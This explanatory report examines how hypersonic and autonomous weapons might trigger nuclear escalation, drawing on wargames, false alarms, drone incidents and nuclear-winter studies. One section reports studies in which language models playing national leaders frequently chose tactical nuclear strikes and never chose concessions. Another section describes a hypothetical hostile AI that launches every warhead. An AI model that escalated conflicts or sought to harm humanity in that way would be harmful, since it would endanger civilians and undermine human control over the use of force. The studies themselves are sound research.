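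In this case, the risk of mistaking a hypersonic strike for a nuclear attack depends on whether the target also serves nuclear forces. Acton calls this overlap "entanglement". Some missiles and aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and submarines with nuclear missiles share ports with submarines that have none. Most importantly, the same satellites, radars and communication links often support both nuclear and conventional operations.

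US early-warning satellites detect nuclear attacks on the United States, but they also alert the defences that protect American forces overseas from conventional ballistic missiles. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) expected that, once the United States had retired older systems, it would depend on only six satellites for warning of a nuclear attack and four for communicating with its nuclear forces, with a few ground stations and aircraft as backup. During the Cold War, an enemy would generally have needed nuclear weapons to destroy such systems, but conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyberattacks can now threaten them.

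Acton, Li and Zhao describe how Washington could misread an attack on its early-warning satellites. In their scenario, China disables the satellites to help its conventional missiles get past the defences of US bases in Asia. This also weakens Washington's ability to detect a nuclear attack, so it may conclude that China blinded the satellites to get nuclear missiles past the defences of the American homeland. They call this "misinterpreted warning".

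Russia could similarly mistake a US strike on its early-warning radars for preparation for a nuclear strike. These radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack satellites, so the United States might destroy them to protect its own satellites.

Target ambiguity would remain even if every government knew that every hypersonic missile was conventional, because a conventional warhead can still disable a radar that warns of nuclear missiles or a mobile launcher that fires them. The US decision to build only conventional hypersonic missiles therefore addresses ambiguity about warheads but not about targets. It may also make attacks on shared systems more likely, because leaders are more willing to use a conventional weapon than a nuclear one.

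*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) identifies a way that gliders in particular could increase entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces, in addition to threatening systems that already serve both. Ground radars detect gliders so late that early-warning satellites would probably be the best existing means of detecting their launch. If the United States deploys conventional gliders, Russia's satellites, and possibly China's, will therefore have a role in conventional war that they may not have had before, and the United States will have a new reason to attack them.

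The table compares gliders with older means of attack.

| Source of confusion | Glider | Ballistic missile | Subsonic cruise missile | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead | Yes, if a nuclear version may exist | Yes, if a nuclear version may exist | Yes, if a nuclear version may exist | No warhead |
| Destination | Yes, especially at long range | Little after the rocket burns out | Yes, but it flies slowly | Does not apply |
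| Target | Yes, if the target serves nuclear forces | Yes, if the target serves nuclear forces | Yes, if the target serves nuclear forces | Yes, and spying can look like sabotage |
| Short warning | Yes, especially from ground radar | Yes, at short range or on a flattened arc | Only if radar detects it late | Often no warning at all |

A ban on gliders would therefore not solve most of these problems. Acton and colleagues consider cyberattacks especially risky, because code meant only to collect intelligence may look like code designed to disable a system. Hunting submarines creates the same problem, because China could not tell whether the US Navy was looking for Chinese attack submarines or for the ones that carry nuclear missiles.

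### From fear to nuclear launch

China and Russia have worried for years that the United States could destroy much of their nuclear force, perhaps with conventional weapons alone, and intercept whatever survived. Acton and colleagues think that losing radars or command posts in a conventional war would sharpen this fear. They expect the first reactions to stop short of nuclear use. Russia might move mobile missiles out of their bases, put bombers on alert or make nuclear threats. The United States could interpret these measures as preparations to strike and take measures of its own, bringing both sides closer to nuclear war as each tried to protect itself.

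It is harder to explain why such a mistake would lead to a nuclear launch. US missile submarines are hidden at sea, so neither China nor Russia can destroy much of the American ability to retaliate. A leader who wrongly felt sure that an American attack was coming would therefore gain little protection by launching first. Acton and colleagues suggest that Russia might instead launch a limited nuclear strike to terrify the United States into stopping its attacks. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Almost all Chinese analysts trust the pledge, but foreign officials and experts are more sceptical that it would survive an attack on China's nuclear forces.

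US strategy includes "damage limitation", which means destroying enemy nuclear weapons before they can be used. This depends on sensors that can find mobile missiles, so an attack on those sensors could persuade Washington that it had to act at once or lose the chance to destroy the missiles. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review also threatened a possible nuclear response to attacks on nuclear command systems. Acton calls that threat disproportionate and doubts that adversaries would believe it.

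Acton and colleagues write that officials and experts in China and Russia generally do not regard inadvertent escalation as a serious danger. They think this view makes escalation more likely, because leaders who rule out accidents will interpret ambiguous events as deliberate. Some Russian specialists are more worried, and warn in a chapter published by the Carnegie Moscow Center (2017) that entanglement could quickly turn a local clash between great powers into a nuclear war.

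### Gliders as protection for a deterrent

Russia argues that gliders reduce the fear of a disarming attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited US and Soviet missile defences so that neither country could hope to escape retaliation. In 2022 Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, repeated Putin's case for the Avangard glider, saying that Russia "had no choice but to work on hypersonic weapons" after the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. If gliders ensure that some retaliation gets through, the United States has less to gain from striking first, and Russia has less reason to fear that it will.

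Lee accepts this argument for long-range gliders such as Avangard but sees the danger in shorter-range missiles, which give an advantage to a country that attacks a neighbour by surprise. A limit on long-range gliders alone could therefore remove the type that may steady a crisis. However, US homeland defences work best against a few missiles from a country like North Korea, as Lee notes, so Russia could probably overwhelm them without gliders. The argument for gliders is stronger if they are insurance against better American defences in future.

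Gliders may also provoke those better defences. Borrie, Dowler and Podvig write that US supporters of missile defence used Chinese and Russian gliders to argue for sensors in space. They expected Russia to respond with more gliders or other new weapons. Gliders could therefore make a first strike less tempting but still contribute to an arms race.

Lee also complains more broadly that arms-control proposals "have yet to determine exactly what problems hypersonic weapons pose" to strategic stability. Taken literally, this is unfair, because a year earlier Bugos and Reif had listed warhead and target ambiguity, short response times, arms racing and the combined effect of several new technologies. But Lee is right that a list does not show which problem matters most. Klare calls target ambiguity "equally worrisome" to warhead ambiguity, though the two need different remedies. Keeping nuclear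 and conventional missiles visibly separate would help with warhead ambiguity but would not protect a radar that serves both nuclear and conventional forces.

### Evidence from alarms, games and past conflicts

The early strike and the causes of confusion are well supported, because governments have described what they want the missiles for, and the shared satellites and dual-purpose missiles exist. The later steps rest mostly on scenarios. Klare introduces a clash in the South China Sea with "It is easy to imagine", and Lee's strike on Pakistan is also hypothetical. Evidence about how frightened leaders behave has to come from other kinds of events.

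False alarms show how warning crews react in peacetime. In November 1979, a training scenario made US warning computers show a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no launches. In January 1995, Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket whose flight resembled that of a Trident missile. Officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before concluding, within minutes, that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

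In both cases, people found the mistake by checking other data or waiting. The crews had working sensors and little reason to expect a war, so these cases are reassuring only about peacetime. A strike on radars and satellites would remove the means of checking when officers were expecting an attack.

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues reported on a crisis wargame with 580 players, in which some teams learned that their nuclear command systems were vulnerable to cyberattack. The fear of losing control did not push these teams into early nuclear use, but it encouraged some to automate launches or delegate launch authority. Teams that had cyberweapons attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Players do not face real destruction, so their restraint is weak evidence about a real crisis.

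Nuclear powers have rarely fought each other. When Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, the Soviet Union raised the alert level of its missile forces in the Far East for several days. Perkovich (2026) notes that a country may do this to prepare a launch, send a threat or protect its missiles, and that an opponent has trouble telling which. The episode supports the idea that conventional fighting leads to nuclear alerts, but neither side escalated further.

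In May 2025 India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile heading for Nur Khan was nuclear. Pakistan did not launch a nuclear weapon, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire within a day. Sanaullah identified the missile as a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that flies at about Mach 3.

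## How autonomous weapons could speed up or widen a war

Pakistani officers had less than a minute to judge the missile heading for Nur Khan in 2025. Such time pressure can lead armed forces to hand more of the work to machines, which critics of autonomous weapons fear would make a war between nuclear powers harder to control. Opposing machines might exchange fire faster than commanders could stop them. Leaders might use force more readily if it put none of their soldiers' lives at risk. Swarms of drones might find the submarines and trucks that carry nuclear missiles. Officers might approve a machine's recommendation without really checking it. Armed forces have little experience of autonomous weapons fighting each other, so most of the evidence on these risks comes from wargames, simulations and accidents.

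### What armed forces use in late 2026

In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both sides towards autonomy. Operators often lose contact with a drone just before impact, because Russian jammers cut the link or a steep dive breaks the satellite connection. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have target lock, software that keeps the drone on course to a target the operator has marked on the video feed, even if the link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that all the systems now in the field keep significant human involvement, especially in choosing the target, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. Under the Pentagon's definition, a drone with target lock is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected what it hits. But once the link has gone, the operator cannot call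 off the attack, even if civilians come into view.

Russia has moved in the same direction. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reported in October that Russia's long-range Geran drones can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, which makes jamming satellite signals less effective. This automates the route but not the choice of target. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, described a more serious case, in which Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module with readable object-recognition code in the drone's wreckage. If the headline is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. The code can show what the drone could recognise, but it may not show whether an operator had also marked the target.

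Air defence has been more fully automated for much longer. Since at least the 1980s, some warships and missile batteries have had a mode that detects and shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for a person to approve each shot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that armed forces have not used these modes widely in combat. He also said that most drones in Ukraine are remotely controlled and do not really cooperate with one another. Swarms that coordinate their own attacks are therefore still mostly in the future, though Klare lists US plans for armed drones that would defend crewed fighters and for uncrewed vessels that would launch missiles in wartime.

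### Flash war

A "flash war" is a conflict that automated systems escalate before people can intervene. Suppose two navies have put their defences on automatic during a crisis, and one side's system mistakes a patrol for an attack and fires. The other side's system fires back within seconds, perhaps at a launcher further from the scene, and the first system fires again. By the time the commanders understand what has happened, both sides have lost sailors and have a reason to continue.

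Commanders could avoid this by making their machines wait for approval, but competition discourages them from doing so. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has asked how the United States would respond to rivals whose machines made bad decisions faster. Scharre thinks this could produce an arms race in speed. He also doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions as people do when they follow vague orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war.

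In a simple model, faster machines allow more replies before a commander can step in, but the fighting escalates only if each reply uses more force than the attack it answers. Suppose each side answers an attack with *k* times the force it has just received, so that the force changes by a factor of *k*ⁿ after *n* replies. If the machines reply every ten seconds and a commander needs five minutes to step in, there will be 30 replies first. If *k* is 1.2, the last reply is nearly 240 times as strong as the original attack, though real forces would run out of weapons within range long before that. If *k* is 0.9, the last reply is about 4 per cent as strong as the original attack.

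The term comes from the "flash crash" on US financial markets on 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account. At 2.32 that afternoon a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading and ignored price and time. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even while prices were falling. In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts, and the buy orders waiting in the market shrank to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

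At 2.45 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3.08 they had almost recovered. Meanwhile, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

The crash shows that automated systems can interact to produce a result nobody wanted, but the machines did not start it. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile. The closest military parallel would be a commander who gives a machine a badly designed order, which other machines then amplify.

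During the market crash, the exchange could halt all trading at once, and prices could recover because the crash had destroyed nothing physical. CNAS (2018), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, warned that battlefields lack such fail-safes. But distance would slow a war. A trade takes a fraction of a second, while a missile may need minutes to arrive and a ship hours to come within range. Cyber and electronic warfare come closest to the speed of trading, and defenders there may have to let machines respond without human approval.

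RAND, a US research institute, explored the problem with a wargame for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game imagined a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and US allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. RAND reported that the speed of these systems did lead to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, describes the main moves:

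1. The United States launched a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier. Japan and the United States then held an exercise with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic, and China only watched.
2. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
3. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
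4. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
5. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China attacked the Japanese and US fleets with missiles, and the fleets withdrew with casualties.

In this account, confusion and the apparent low risk of attacking machines seem to have done more than speed to escalate the conflict. The Americans did not understand why China's AI had chosen the blockade, and China may have thought that sinking an uncrewed ship carried little risk. RAND concluded that escalation was less likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, and most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. The game shows that such a sequence is plausible but not how likely it is, because different players might have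 made different choices.

Burgess Laird, who worked on the RAND report, wrote in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that exaggerated predictions had too much influence on the discussion of AI in war. Scharre thinks it might take several decades before combat along a whole front becomes too fast for humans to control. Better AI could shorten that time, but armed forces would still have to build the weapons and learn to use them.

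### Force without soldiers at risk

Leaders hesitate to send soldiers into danger partly because voters and families hold them responsible for deaths. They face much less blame for losing a drone, so they may send drones on missions they would not order a pilot to fly. More missions near a rival's forces mean more clashes, and any clash could grow into a war. This argument also applies to remotely piloted drones, but it is stronger for autonomous ones because a government can send more of them than it has pilots to control.

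A clash may be easier to contain when no crew is involved. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested this with 28 players who had military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost a Predator drone and three had lost a crewed plane with its four crew members, but the scenarios were otherwise identical.

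| Team's response | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military operation to recover wreckage or remains | 1, only if easy | 2 |
| Expressed a wish to punish the attacker | 0 | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that it was "not going to war over a Predator". They still wanted to deter another attack, so they proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, armed escorts and shows of force. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar scenario. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

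Some real cases fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Donald Trump said "We had nobody in the drone", and the United States responded with a cyberattack. Unlike the wargames, which varied only the aircraft, these cases differed in other ways that may also have affected the response.

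Seven games are too few for statistical conclusions, and players who face no real consequences may take more risks than they would in a crisis. All the players came from the American military, and civilian leaders might worry more about public opinion. Lin-Greenberg also notes that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response. The games and the survey tested how officers react to losing a drone, not how a country reacts when an enemy's drone kills its people. Sinking a crewed ship with an autonomous weapon would probably cause as much anger as sinking it with a piloted aircraft.

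A muted reaction may also encourage attacks on drones, as Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame. Lin-Greenberg later wrote in a book that drone use can "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. The overall risk of escalation depends on the number of clashes and the chance that each one escalates. If drones tripled the number of clashes and halved that chance, the overall risk would rise by about half. No one has measured either figure for a confrontation between nuclear powers.

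### Swarms and the hidden nuclear forces

A swarm, a large group of drones that share information and coordinate their movements, could search for many hidden submarines and mobile launchers at once. A rival that feared losing its ability to retaliate might keep its missiles on higher alert, give junior officers authority to launch, or fire early in a crisis. It might take these steps even if the swarm could not find its weapons, as long as it believed the swarm might.

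The size of the ocean makes submarines very hard to find. A submarine that leaves port at 10 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within 240 kilometres after a day, an area of about 180,000 square kilometres if the port is surrounded by open water. After a week, the area is nearly 9 million square kilometres. A drone that moves at the same speed and detects submarines up to 5 kilometres away can search about 2,400 square kilometres a day. Searching the smaller area in a day would take about 75 such drones, and searching the larger one in a day would take about 3,700. If the drones could detect a quiet submarine only within 1 kilometre, searching the larger area in a day would take about 18,500.

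These figures assume that the drones never miss a submarine, never search the same water twice and can report what they find, which is difficult underwater. The figures also show why the attacker would do better to wait outside a port and follow each submarine as it left. The defender could respond by escorting its submarines out or attacking the drones.

The attacker would also have to find almost every submarine at about the same time. If it had a 90 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would find all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. A single surviving submarine could still destroy many cities. Swarms are therefore more worrying for a country with only one or two submarines at sea.

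On land, drones can communicate more easily, but launchers can hide in tunnels or under trees, and air defences can shoot the drones down. An attacker may be able to avoid those defences by launching from inside the country. In June 2025 Ukraine used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian air bases and attacked parked aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports that Ukraine counted 41 aircraft hit, that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target.

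Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But bombers standing in the open at known airfields are the easiest part of a nuclear force to find, and the attack left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles intact. The attack showed that cheap drones can damage nuclear forces in a conventional war, but not how a government would react if it thought it was losing its ability to retaliate.

Autonomy can also help a country keep its ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. A separate RAND paper (2020) describes Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that a submarine would launch after an American first strike. The drone would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres per hour and avoid US defences on its own, because its operators could not easily communicate with it. Such a weapon makes a disarming strike less attractive, but it may be impossible to recall after launch.

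### Deference to machine advice

An officer can be responsible for a decision but have little influence over it. When a machine combines data from many sensors and recommends an action, the officer may have little time and no separate way to check the recommendation. If the machine has usually been right, rejecting its output seems riskier than accepting it. The officer may then approve the action and give an order based on an error in the data or the software.

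One night in September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet military, was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the early-warning system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Petrov knew that the satellite system was new and thought that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar crews saw nothing. He later recalled thinking that the chance of a real attack was about even, but he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning.

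Scharre argues that an automated system would have just followed its programming. It would not have taken into account whether a new sensor could be trusted, whether the attack made sense or how many people would die if the system was wrong. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, replied that developers can train modern language models to be cautious and consider such context.

A simple machine could also have avoided the error if its rules had required radar to confirm any satellite warning. Petrov's case is therefore good evidence for independent checks but weaker evidence that people always judge better than machines. His job was to report the warning, not to decide whether to launch, and his superiors might have rejected the false alarm themselves.

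During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The accidents show the danger of relying on a machine to identify targets, since an automated system can mistake friendly aircraft for threats even with human supervisors. They do not show whether automated defences make more mistakes than people, which would require counting the systems' correct decisions and human errors in similar conditions. They also do not show whether such mistakes would escalate a war, because the aircraft and the batteries were on the same side.

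Automated defences can also give leaders more time. A ship that can stop the first missiles on its own gives its government time to find out who fired them and why. Without such a defence, commanders might feel they had to destroy the enemy's launchers first. Scharre also sees a case for using AI in nuclear warning, where faster and more reliable analysis could leave leaders more of the few minutes they have to decide. But if they simply approve the technology's advice, it can take much of the decision away from them.

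### Maven and the Minab school strike

In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, AI sped up targeting on a large scale while humans still approved strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. This average does not show how carefully officers checked each target, because many people can work at once and planners may have prepared targets long in advance.

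One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

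The public evidence does not establish whether Maven recommended the school as a target or how long anyone spent checking it. If the intelligence was out of date, a slower process might have caught the error or repeated it. Human approval did not prevent the disaster, but the case does not prove that AI caused it.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also had language models play national leaders to study what advice they might give in a crisis. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario and found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depended heavily on the scenario's details.

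Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw the actions described in words, without numbers to show which were more extreme.

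Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened in only three games, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme action, and the game's accident simulation raised it to the maximum.

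GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. The time limit marked the end of play, after which a losing side could not recover. That pressure is unlike a short warning time, when someone has only a few minutes to interpret a radar signal. Payne also cautions that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference.

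Other researchers have found models more restrained. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The countries avoided war in the first version, though they held nuclear demonstrations, and in the second, where one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only in the third version, when League and Dawson told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

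League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the objective matters more than any built-in aggression. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, which may also explain the difference from Payne's results. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to separate the two explanations. Even that would not show how closely a model's choices resemble those of human leaders, because repeating a game measures a model's habits precisely without revealing whether they are biased.

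These experiments don't show what a government would do with a model's advice, because no human leader was there to accept or reject it. But if League and Dawson are right about objectives, the wording of the request could matter as much as the choice of model. For example, an officer who asked how to win a border dispute might get more dangerous advice than one who asked how to end it.

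## Whether the danger is existential

In Payne's simulated crises, tactical nuclear strikes were common, but all-out nuclear war happened in only three of 21 games. The stakes of limiting hypersonic and autonomous weapons depend on how often a real war would go that far and on who would survive it. Some supporters of limits call the danger existential, which strictly means that it could end humanity or cause a collapse from which civilisation never recovered.

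### What the word means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its technical meaning in the early 2000s. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines it as a risk that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in the university's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, describes it more plainly as either everyone dying or civilisation collapsing and being unable to recover.

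Global catastrophic risk is a looser term that covers serious damage to human well-being across the world. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) acknowledge in *Extinction of the human species* that it has no single precise definition. A war that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

Bostrom uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why the distinction matters. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the second would also prevent all future generations.

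Philosophers still disagree about exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to judge a catastrophe by what eventually happens or by humanity's prospects just afterwards. Suppose a nuclear war cut the chance of a good long-term future from 90 to 50 per cent, and the survivors then recovered. The war would not be existential if judged by its outcome, but it might be if judged by humanity's prospects just after it.

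### Who calls these weapons existential

When Klare's report appeared in February 2023, the American news site Common Dreams wrote that new weapons, including autonomous ones and hypersonic missiles, posed "a potentially existential threat". The phrase was the reporter's own. In the preface and summary, Klare writes of "potentially catastrophic consequences" and "the risks of Armageddon", and defines the threat to strategic stability as the accidental, unintended or premature use of nuclear weapons in a great-power crisis, without claiming that this would cause extinction.

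Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch spoke of "the existential dangers posed by autonomous weapons systems" in a November 2026 joint statement on the humanitarian case against them. The statement lists grave harms, but none of them could plausibly end humanity, so Coyle was probably using "existential" for emphasis. Thomas Modly, the former acting US Navy Secretary, used the word differently, for a threat to the existence of one country.

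### Nuclear war and famine

Hypersonic and autonomous weapons could contribute to an existential catastrophe by setting off a nuclear war. Most of the deaths might then come from hunger. Warheads that hit cities start fires, and intense enough fires lift soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot stays there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground, so harvests fail far from the fighting. Scientists call the severe form of this cooling nuclear winter.

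ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. A team led from Rutgers University produced these estimates by running models of the climate, crops and fisheries with six different amounts of soot. The table shows three of the six cases. The countries in the study had a total population of 6.7 billion in 2010.

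| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Warheads on cities | Killed directly | Fall in crop calories | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 7% | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | Up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | About 90% | 5.3 billion |

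The last column depends heavily on what governments do after the war. The researchers assumed that countries would stop trading food and would give people half of the grain that livestock now eat. If people instead ate all of the livestock's grain, wasted nothing and shared food evenly worldwide, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. With that much soot, the toll could therefore range from the direct deaths alone to more than 2.5 billion.

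Other scientists doubt that so much soot would reach the stratosphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Reisner and colleagues predict the fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces the split to the 1980s, when the astrophysicist Carl Sagan warned of nuclear winter and the weapons physicist Edward Teller called him a "propagandizer". Later studies softened the most extreme predictions of freezing but still found catastrophic cooling. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe effects since then, while scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories have been more sceptical.

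Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in doubt about nuclear winter, because there is less reason to build weapons for a first strike if even a successful one would starve the attacker. But Ross's article appeared in the journal of the Arms Control Association, which has its own policy goals, and neither side's interests affect how high the smoke would rise.

Congress requested an independent review, which the National Academies published in 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee assessed existing research but ran no models of its own, and its task excluded radioactive fallout. It found especially large uncertainties in how much of a modern city would burn, what the fires would emit, and how societies would react. Each step from detonation to famine adds uncertainty, so the death toll is the least certain figure. Ross reads the literature as showing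 broad agreement that large amounts of soot at high altitude would cool the planet substantially.

The committee also suggested that researchers model more realistic wars, the largest involving 2,000 warheads, and judged that countries would probably use about half of their arsenals. The Rutgers team's worst case has 4,400 warheads hitting cities alone, so 5 billion deaths is probably near the upper end of what today's arsenals could cause. A war half that size could still cause more than half the cooling, because once smoke is thick enough, adding more blocks little extra sunlight. At the launch, the committee called for less attention to extreme cases and more to the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

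Nuclear war would also damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that an India-Pakistan war that produced 5 million tonnes of soot would cause up to 75,000 extra deaths over the following century. That is a tiny fraction of the deaths the Rutgers team expected from hunger in the same case.

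### From famine to extinction

Even in the Rutgers team's worst case, about a billion people in the countries studied would survive both the explosions and the famine. Australia would fare best because its wheat harvest holds up in the models. Extinction would require something else to kill the survivors on every continent. Bostrom writes that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why the survivors would never rebuild.

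Ord wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* that he knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war with current arsenals to human extinction, nor of a solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. But he was writing two years before New START expired, and he expected stockpiles to rise afterwards, "perhaps a long way".

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, reached a similar conclusion by asking whether a hostile AI could exterminate humanity. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that Vermeer's team imagined an AI that could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. The AI still could not target everyone, produce as much ash as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, or irradiate all usable farmland. A few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species.

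ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken humanity's response to other threats. An engineered disease that a rich world could contain might kill everyone left in a starving one. This is a better reason to take extinction seriously than the soot alone, though it requires a second disaster.

### A chain of invented probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives a rough comparison of the risks. The four figures below are invented because nobody has measured them. Each assumes that the previous step has happened.

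1. There is a 20 per cent chance of a war between great powers in the next hundred years.
2. There is a 5 per cent chance that hypersonic or autonomous weapons cause nuclear use in that war that would not otherwise have happened.
3. There is a 30 per cent chance that this nuclear use grows into a full exchange.
4. There is a 1 per cent chance that the full exchange leads to human extinction.

Multiplying the first three gives 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.003, a 0.3 per cent chance that these weapons cause a full nuclear war, or about 1 in 330. Including the fourth gives a 0.003 per cent chance of extinction, or about 1 in 33,000. For comparison, Ord has estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that nuclear war and the famine after it end humanity within a century, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*. That estimate covers nuclear wars from every cause and also rests on judgement.

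The results change as follows when one figure changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Full nuclear war | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| Great-power war: 10% | 0.15% | 0.0015% |
| Great-power war: 40% | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| Nuclear use caused by the weapons: 1% | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| Nuclear use caused by the weapons: 20% | 1.2% | 0.012% |
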